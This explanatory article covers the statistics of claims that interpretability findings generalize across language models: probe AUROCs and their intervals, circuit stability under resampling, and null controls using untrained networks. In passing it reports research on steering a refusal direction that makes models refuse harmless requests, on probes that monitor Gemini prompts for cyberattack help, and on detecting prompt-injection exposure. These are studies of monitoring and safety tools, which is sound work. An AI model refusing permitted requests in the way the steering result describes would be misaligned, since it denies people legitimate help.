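# Statistical evidence for claims that interpretability methods generalize across models

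## What it means to say that an interpretability method generalizes across models

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining what happens inside it. In a language model, this means examining the activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. A researcher who finds something in these numbers has found it in one model, or in a few, and it may not hold for language models in general. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, includes among them extending findings from particular models to larger ones, or to entire classes, without enough testing. How much testing is enough depends on what the author claims and how much results differ from one model to the next.

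### Probes, directions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a typical one. They gave language models medical exam questions, marked each answer as correct or hallucinated, and recorded the activations of one layer after the model had read the question and just before it answered. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the answer will be wrong. When such a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. In this study, changing the neurons that best signalled hallucination affected the models' output hardly more than changing random neurons did.

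A direction is a vector in activation space, which researchers usually find by subtracting one average activation from another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of the model Qwen 2.5-7B, takes the average activations over altruistic responses and subtracts the average over non-altruistic ones. Researchers can read a direction by measuring how far a new activation points along it, or steer with it by adding it to the activations or removing it and observing how the model's behaviour changes. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes the much-studied refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

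A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose carries out some behaviour. The components are often attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an induction circuit, for example, one head tracks which token preceded which, and another uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. The standard evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means switching the components off and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence alone establishes only the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, and leaves open whether other components could account for the behaviour equally well.

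### Rebuilding, recurring, carrying over

Authors use "generalizes" for at least three claims, and the evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

Sometimes the claim is that a procedure works again when researchers repeat it on a new model. They collect labelled examples from that model and use them to fit a new probe or compute a new direction, so only the procedure is reused. Armstrong and colleagues did this in eleven models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with a "correctness direction" that scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question. On the science questions of the ARC-Challenge test, it raised accuracy from 58% to 93% in Qwen2.5-72B but only from 45% to 49% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy fell from 37% to 34% in Llama-3.2-1B. By their own criterion, the procedure generalized to nine of the eleven models.

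A different claim is that a finding recurs in other models. Interpretability researchers call the strong form of this claim the universality hypothesis, which *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) states as the idea that models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits. Testing it requires deciding what counts as the same. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job after retraining. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which two circuits might match: what they do, when in training they appear, where in the network they sit, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Circuits can match in some of these respects but not others. Trott looked for heads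 that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a suite of models built for research, using nine separately trained copies of each size. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in almost all of the models. Their location varied more; in the smallest size, they were in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Previous-token heads therefore recur more consistently in timing than in position, and a paper that reports only that they recur leaves out this useful detail. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, criticizes the universality literature in general for the same kind of omission.

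The third claim is that a tool built in one model also works in another. The two models' activations may differ in length and axes, so the tool normally has to be translated first. Armstrong and colleagues run both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and use the map to translate the tool. This procedure uses no labels from the receiving model.

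Recurrence does not guarantee that a direct transplant will work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes training runs that learn the same features, in the sense that a rotation aligns them, but whose raw directions differ. Successful rebuilding does not show that anything recurs, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and its own labels will use any usable signal in the new model, even if a quite different mechanism produces it. Carrying gives better evidence of recurrence. Anyone can rebuild a refusal direction from the same prompts, so Armstrong and colleagues value its successful transfer mainly as evidence that the two mechanisms correspond.

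### Which models the claim is about

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Changing any of these and training again produces another instance. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training data, such as the different sizes of Qwen 2.5. A family includes versions, such as a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which the developer trained further to follow requests. The population of models is all the models a general claim is meant to cover, including untested models and perhaps models nobody has trained yet.

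*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) separates existence claims, of the form "there is a model that can do this", from general ones. One model is enough to prove an existence claim, so the claim doesn't need to refer to a population of models. "Linear probes detect hallucination in language models" is usually meant as more than an existence claim.

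A general claim would ideally rest on a random sample of the population of models, but no such sample exists. Developers train models for commercial or research purposes, as Trott notes, and few set out to cover the space of possible designs. Interpretability also requires access to the weights, which excludes many of the most capable systems. The models that remain are related, so ten fine-tuned variants of Llama provide much less evidence than ten independent models would. *Spanner* (2026), which tries to recover the ancestry of language models from their weights, has a test set with 83 known parent–child pairs, in which a developer made the child by training the parent further. Because comparisons within a line of descent are not independent, it computes its uncertainty over 34 lineages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, similarly gives each model family its own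 terms in the regression, because models in a family tend to succeed and fail together and ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Any statistical inference from tested to untested models assumes that the tested ones resemble draws from the population. An author cannot check this assumption from the calculation itself, but can at least say which population they mean.

### Five sources of variation

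Suppose a probe scores 0.81 in one study. Several things could have changed that score, and the table lists them from the easiest to repeat to the hardest to cover well.

| Source of variation | Repetition that measures it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Redraw the test examples; keep the probe and the model | Intervals in Vankadaru and colleagues |
| Probe seed | Retrain the probe on the same model with another random number or training sample | Five seeds in Armstrong and colleagues |
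| Pretraining seed | Train the model again from other starting weights and in another data order | Nine Pythia copies per size in Trott |
| Version | Test the base model, its tuned forms and later releases | Base against instruction-tuned models in Armstrong and colleagues |
| Family | Test models from other developers | Five families in Armstrong and colleagues |

Repeating a study at one level provides no evidence about the levels below it in the table. The word "seed" is especially confusing because it can refer to different levels. Armstrong and colleagues use five seeds to redraw the prompts that define each tool and the data that fit the map, but they keep the same eleven networks. Trott's nine seeds are nine different networks. A reader who sees "averaged over five seeds" needs to know which kind was used, because rerunning a probe can take minutes, while retraining a model can be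 very expensive.

Collecting more outputs from one model also doesn't increase the number of models sampled. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses psychological experiments on language models, warns against treating many responses from one model as if they were many participants. Those responses share one set of weights and one training history, so even ten thousand of them can give a precise estimate only for that model.

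Moving to another model family changes nearly everything, including the architecture, data, starting weights and tuning. A difference in results between two families therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes, and the comparison cannot show which of them caused it.

### AUROC, intervals and p-values

Most probe studies report an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. To compute it, one compares every positive with every negative, assigns 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averages the results.

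Suppose a probe gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. AUROC compares each hallucinated answer with each correct one, counting 1 point when the hallucinated answer scores higher and ½ for a tie. The 0.9 is higher than both correct scores, which adds 2 points. The 0.6 ties with one and is higher than the other, which adds 1½. The 0.4 is higher only than the 0.2, which adds 1. The total is 4½ points from 6 comparisons, an AUROC of 0.75. A useless probe would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would get 1.

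On a small test even a useless probe will often land some way from 0.5. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the standard error of the AUROC at chance, meaning its typical distance from 0.5 over repeated draws of test items, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1+1}{12\,n_0 n_1}}$$

a result that *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) uses to judge classifiers. For 200 positives and 200 negatives it comes to about 0.029, so roughly 95% of useless probes will score between 0.44 and 0.56. (Strictly, the formula supposes that positives and negatives have identical score distributions, which is more than an AUROC of 0.5 requires. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, derives the large-sample distribution for the weaker condition.)

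Away from chance the usual approximation is the Hanley–McNeil formula. For a true AUROC of $\theta$,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_0 n_1}}$$

where $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. Setting $\theta=0.5$ gives back the chance formula. At $\theta=0.85$, with 200 of each class, the standard error is 0.019.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The bootstrap produces one without a formula by drawing a new test set of the original size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recomputing the AUROC. After a thousand or more such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. On the 200-and-200 test, an AUROC of 0.56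 is 2.1 standard errors above chance, and its two-sided p-value is about 0.04.

That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, provided it was the only test anyone ran. In $m$ independent tests where there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^m$. For a useless probe tried at each of 32 layers, the formula gives 81%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers carry similar information, so the tests are not independent, but it is still far above 5%. Some corrections for multiple testing control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

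### Four medical models

All these intervals depend on which parts of the study we imagine sampling again. An item-level interval estimates how the result would vary with new test examples and the same models, while a model-level interval also accounts for drawing new models. Vankadaru and colleagues' work on hallucination probes shows how much the two can differ. They tested four models on about 21,000 questions each, pooled from four datasets, and published bootstrap intervals over the questions.

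| Model | Parent model | AUROC | 95% item-level interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.803–0.814 | 0.012 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.796 | 0.790–0.803 | 0.013 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.760–0.774 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.857–0.868 | 0.011 |

The intervals are about as narrow as they should be. For BioMistral, the Hanley–McNeil formula predicts a width of 0.012, which matches the bootstrap. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that their estimates are stable under resampling, which is correct for these four models. But the models' scores range from 0.767 to 0.863, a spread of 0.096, and only the intervals for BioMistral and Meditron overlap, just barely. Testing PMC-LLaMA alone would have given a narrow interval around 0.767 and no indication that the next model might score 0.86.

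We can treat the four AUROCs as four draws from a population. Their mean is 0.809 and their standard deviation is 0.040, about thirteen times the standard error from the questions. The usual small-sample calculation puts the population mean between about 0.745 and 0.872, an interval roughly ten times as wide as those in the table. The range for a single new model is wider still, from about 0.67 to 0.95. Four values give only a crude estimate, but more questions would hardly improve it because the questions contribute almost none of the uncertainty.

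*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a 1973 argument by the psychologist Herbert Clark about experiments on language, in which researchers tested a particular list of nouns and verbs but drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A study makes the same mistake if it treats its models as fixed but draws a conclusion about language models in general. Treating models as fixed is appropriate when the question concerns only those models, as in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which compares a given set of models on shared questions. Armstrong and colleagues instead treat their 11 models, which form 110 ordered pairs, as a sample from a wider population. They therefore resample models rather than pairs, which makes their intervals two to three times as wide.

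Even model-level statistical methods tend to overstate the evidence when there are few models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models. The panel here has only four models, and three of them descend from Meta's Llama line.

The pooled AUROC also understates how much the models differ. PMC-LLaMA hallucinated on 75% of the questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, and on 7% of those from PubMedQA-artificial, which a program generated from research abstracts. A probe can therefore do well by recognizing the kind of question. Based on the published counts, ranking PMC-LLaMA's answers only by their dataset's hallucination rate gives an AUROC of 0.758, compared with the probe's 0.767. For Llama-3.1, the same ranking gives 0.667,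 compared with the probe's 0.863. When Vankadaru and colleagues fit probes on MedQA-USMLE alone, the AUROCs for the four models range from 0.558 to 0.779, a spread more than twice that of the pooled figures.

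## Circuits that change with the data, and findings in untrained networks

Hallucination probes score differently in different models, but a circuit can differ even between two analyses of the same model. Researchers need to account for this variation before comparing circuits across models. If two analyses of one network share only half their connections, a 50% overlap between two networks is not evidence that the networks differ.

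### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), and each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test case, has 32,491 edges. The aim is to find a small set of edges, often a few dozen, that accounts for one behaviour.

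Suppose the behaviour is completing "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". For this task, indirect object identification or IOI, researchers write prompts in pairs: a clean one, $x$, and a corrupted one, $x_{corr}$, with the names changed so that "Anna" is no longer the answer. They run the model on both and record what every edge carries. Then they run the clean prompt again but replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted run. This is activation patching, and the edge's score is the resulting change in the output:

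$$S(e,x,x_{corr}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{corr})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the value that edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, and $Y$ measures the output, for example as the gap between the model's scores for "Anna" and "Tom". If patching an edge shrinks the gap from 3.0 to 1.8, the edge's score on that prompt is −1.2. The researcher averages each edge's scores over a dataset of prompts, ranks the edges by the absolute value of the average, and keeps the highest-ranked edges.

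Exact patching takes two model runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that value. EAP-IG refines this method by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

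### One model, a hundred datasets

Because the prompts are a sample, the averages are estimates, and so is the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit varies in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole circuit search on each.

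The variation starts with the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. This would be tolerable if only the average mattered, because when the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But the search then applies a cutoff to the averages, so when many edges are near the cutoff, small shifts add some edges to the circuit and remove others.

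Méloux and colleagues compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one estimation method returned an IOI circuit of 9 edges, and the median circuit across methods had 6. The two circuits shared one edge, so together they contain 9 + 6 − 1 = 14 different edges, and their index is 1/14, or about 0.07.

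The table gives the mean index over all pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. There are no results for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Newly drawn data | Paraphrased | Circuit error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
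| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
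| Mean | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of wording while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. The explanation may be more mundane. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on newly drawn data, so the datasets probably differed in more than how they were resampled. Méloux and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less stable circuits, but they base this on one GPT-2 and two versions of one Llama, and these families differ in much besides size.

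Changing the search settings reduced the overlap between circuits even more. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one reasonable combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave the median circuit, which had 28. They shared 3 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.09. The difference in size accounts for part of this low score, since the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. For its IOI circuits across three random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from where the search stopped adding edges.

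### Testing the 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, so an index of 0.8 means they share 89%. The overall bootstrap mean of 0.56 corresponds to 72%.

Seven of the eight combinations in the table fail. Only SVA in GPT-2 small passes, with a score of 1.00, but its circuit is a single edge under nearly every setting tried, and two one-edge circuits can only score 0 or 1 against each other. The one setting that gave a larger circuit produced 21 edges, which did not include the usual edge.

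Size also matters for less extreme circuits. Under a common setting, the IOI circuits in both Llama models had seven edges. Replacing one edge with another lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which fails, whereas a 25-edge circuit can have two edges replaced and still score 0.85. Datasets with more prompts give more precise averages, which makes a fixed threshold easier to meet. This reasonably rewards careful estimation, but it makes indices hard to compare between papers that use different numbers of prompts.

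The bar also doesn't test whether a circuit reproduces the full model's answers. On newly drawn data, the SVA circuits in Llama-3.2-1B had a mean index of 0.80 but gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of prompts. The low scores need the same caution. In the instruction-tuned Llama, four IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, found by different methods, all had an error of 0.69. With an error that high, it's more likely that none of them captures the behaviour than that several different circuits work equally well. If so, their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do capture it.

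The overlaps look high when compared with chance. Two random sets of $k$ edges from a graph with $E$ edges have an expected index of about $k/(2E-k)$. For 20 edges in GPT-2 small this is 0.0003, and even the lowest figure in the table is around a thousand times as high. *Circuit Condensation*'s 0.53 is 205 times its chance level. Unstable circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but an overlap a thousand times the chance level is still compatible with replacing half the edges.

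Few papers run enough repetitions to apply the bar. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models distinguish living things from objects, reports indices between 0.8 and 1.0 from three runs. Three runs make only three pairs, which is too few to apply the bar, even though the indices look high enough to pass.

### When several circuits are right

More prompts would solve the problem if noise were its only cause. Another possible cause is non-identifiability, which more prompts can't fix because two or more explanations fit all the evidence the method can collect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, Dirupo, gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, either 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

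The output still equals X if either A or B is switched off, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network on every input. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle which is right, because {A} and {B} are equally small and play the same role in the network. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out {B}, because the full network then outputs 1, while {B}, which leaves A out, predicts 0. Doing the same with B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. This works because the network is tiny and the two pathways are known in advance. In a language model, finding the interventions that separate the candidate circuits is an open problem.

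Non-identifiability would produce an unstable circuit, but Méloux and colleagues point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since sampling noise and crude approximation also make circuits unstable. Nor does a stable circuit prove identifiability, since a search that broke every tie in favour of A would return {A} each time and score a perfect 1.

Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced EAP-IG's scoring with one that weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changes at that step. Across four sets of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the behaviour about as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026), working on image classifiers, keeps a component only if it is selected often enough under random deletions, and abstains on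 borderline cases. Its mean index across 40 seeds was 0.973, but the seeds vary the deletions, so this score does not measure the effect of using a new set of images.

Wu and colleagues could not remove the variation from rephrasing. When they found a separate circuit for each SVA prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They argue that the model has different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every template. This seems to conflict with the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased data. Both results could hold if averaging over a mixture of phrasings produces a similar blend of circuits each time.

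### A stable core

Méloux and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a few important edges could recur in every circuit while the minor ones change. Their data give some support for such a core, though a very small one. They found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, varying the data and all the settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared. By the published frequencies, four of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most frequent, from the MLP block of layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%.

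Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a core accounts for the circuits' performance in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare words to common ones, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia. Circuits from different bands looked different, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

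A null result like this is informative only if the test can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same analysis detected the difference. They also found that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges, can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which would make nearly any circuit seem to work on nearly any band.

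Other methods provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated searches. *CIRCUS* (2026) found that edges in all 25 of its configurations had about 70 times the average influence of edges in only one. Some of this difference is expected, since strong edges are the most likely to pass any cutoff.

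*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is evidence against the core account. It varied eight analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and found that the resulting circuits agreed in function barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). It covers one model and one task. Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts and kept the method fixed, so a shared core may persist when the data change but not when the method does. Testing whether two models have the same circuit therefore requires using one method on both and first measuring how consistent the circuits found within each model are.

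### Findings in untrained networks

A finding can be stable and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis flagged brain regions as responding to the emotions in the pictures. It tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, and Bennett's team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some volumes were bound to appear significant by chance.

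*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they tested the main axes of variation in these averages for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. These are false positives like those in the salmon study, and a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them.

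They also trained a probe that predicted sentiment better than chance. No correction will remove this result, because the probe can in fact predict the label. Even in a random network, each word has its own vector, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words occurred, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The information comes from the text, and only the probe has been trained.

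The proposed remedy is a null control: run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights, and see whether the trained model does better. With $B$ random networks,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If 2 of 100 random networks match the trained model, $p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20. These networks don't need training, which saves compute.

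The researchers applied this with 100 randomizations to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one at each layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. For this probe, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer, while trained layers improved it slightly, and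 the final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones.

A failed test does not show that the information is absent. The outer layers of BERT do contain parts of speech, but so would random layers fed the same words. The control isolates what the trained model contributes, and the result depends on which parts are randomized. For the place-name result, randomizing the embeddings would count everything the trained embeddings encode as part of that contribution, while keeping them counts only what the layers above add.

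Shuffling the labels, a more familiar control, can be far too lenient. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physical equations, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroys the smoothness, and every concept in the study passed this control easily. The study instead compared against untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Of these, only the comparison with networks trained on other equations can provide evidence that a finding is specific to the equation.

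Some recent findings largely survive comparison with untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in individual activation values, then repeated the search on untrained versions of three models. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the paper's threshold in untrained Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in untrained Mistral 7B. The contrast with the trained models is large, but with one random network per model, the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

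Comparison with untrained networks matters more for claims about many models than for claims about one, because artefacts that come from the input replicate very well across models. A sentiment probe that relies on word choice, for example, will beat chance in any network that receives the words. Probing ten more models would give ten more successes, which would look like impressive replication. Comparing each of the ten with its own untrained counterpart would show that the probe can beat chance even when the network has learned nothing.

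Even a finding that clearly passes this test leaves questions open. Training may have added information that the model doesn't use, as with the hallucination neurons in Vankadaru and colleagues' study, and several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well. A direction that steers a model needs a different control, such as random directions in the same trained model. The interpretability tool may also contribute less than it seems to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a language model's activations down into features people can interpret. It left the language model intact but froze parts of the autoencoders at random values, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as fully trained ones.

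## Small AUROC differences between probing methods

Papers often compare two probing methods on the same trained model and report that one beats the other by a few points of AUROC (a point is 0.01). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report such a lead in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They designed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini models. To test whether the designs worked elsewhere, they also trained probes of the same designs on activations from the open model Gemma-2 9B, using public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news topics.

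Each design's score on a dataset is the median over 100 probe seeds. The best design came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. It reached a median AUROC of 0.975 across datasets, against 0.944 for logistic regression, a lead of 3.1 points. The text mentions 12 datasets, but the published table lists nine, with medians of 0.983 and 0.951, so the lead is about the same. AlphaEvolve scored its candidates only on cyberattack data, so it could not overfit the public datasets, which makes the lead more credible.

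### The linear probe that scored 0.814

The logistic regression figures come from an earlier study, described below. Kramár and colleagues also trained their own linear probe, and its median was only 0.814. Both methods compute a weighted sum of activations, but their results differed by 13 points. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The AlphaEvolve design would have led by 16 points if it had been compared with their own linear probe.

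They noticed the problem and used the stronger baseline for the headline comparison, but they kept the weak one in another appendix. There they conclude that design matters about ten times as much as seed, because the best design beats the worst by 10.9 points and the best seed adds 1.1. The worst design is the badly trained linear probe. If logistic regression replaces it, the ratio is closer to three.

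A weak baseline can be hard to spot on some datasets. The linear probe scored 0.97 on each of the three news datasets, about the same as logistic regression, but on virtue ethics it scored 0.67 while logistic regression scored 0.99.

A comparison can also be unfair when both methods are trained with identical settings, since the settings may suit only one of them. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answers with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe trained with the same hyperparameters reached 32%. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also used one configuration throughout, but its linear probes scored higher (0.948 to 0.972, depending on the layer) than its small neural networks (0.892 to 0.947). Both rankings may be right for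 their tasks, but neither study shows how well the lower-scoring probe would do with settings chosen for it.

The difference in AUROC also depends on which features the baseline includes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Adding hidden states to the answer's log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but the gain was only about 0.05 when the baseline also included simple features of the question.

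### Best seed and median seed

Kramár and colleagues report that picking the best of 100 seeds by test score adds 0.5 to 1.5 points on the public datasets, depending on the design. Nobody deploying a probe can pick a seed this way. In their main cyberattack experiments, they also used a more realistic method, picking the seed with the lowest loss on separate validation data. Averaged over ten designs, this reduced the test loss (a weighted error rate) by 0.008 compared with the median seed, whereas picking on the test data would have reduced it by 0.021. For one design, the seed picked on validation data was slightly worse than the median.

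Unlike the median, the best score also depends on how many seeds the researchers tried. If seed scores are roughly normal, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 about 1.5. A gain of 1.1 points from 100 seeds therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, and the best of 10 would have been only about 0.7 points above the average.

The median seed's score estimates how well a probe will perform if it is trained once. Choosing the best seed on validation data and scoring it on fresh test data estimates the performance of training 100 probes and deploying one, which is sensible when probes take little compute to train. Comparing one method's best seed with another's single run is misleading, because 1.1 points is already a third of the lead over logistic regression. With fixed data and the usual regularization, logistic regression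 has a single optimum, so every seed gives the same probe and choosing among seeds can't improve its score.

For the cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues applied the same procedure to every design. They repeatedly resampled each design's seeds, picked the best seed on validation data and compared test losses. The probe they selected beat both linear baselines in every resample but beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of them, so they don't claim that either is better. The procedure resamples the seeds but not the test prompts.

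### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

The logistic regression baseline and the public datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2 9B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. If each latent represents one concept, a probe that reads 16 or 128 well-chosen latents might need less data than one that reads every raw activation.

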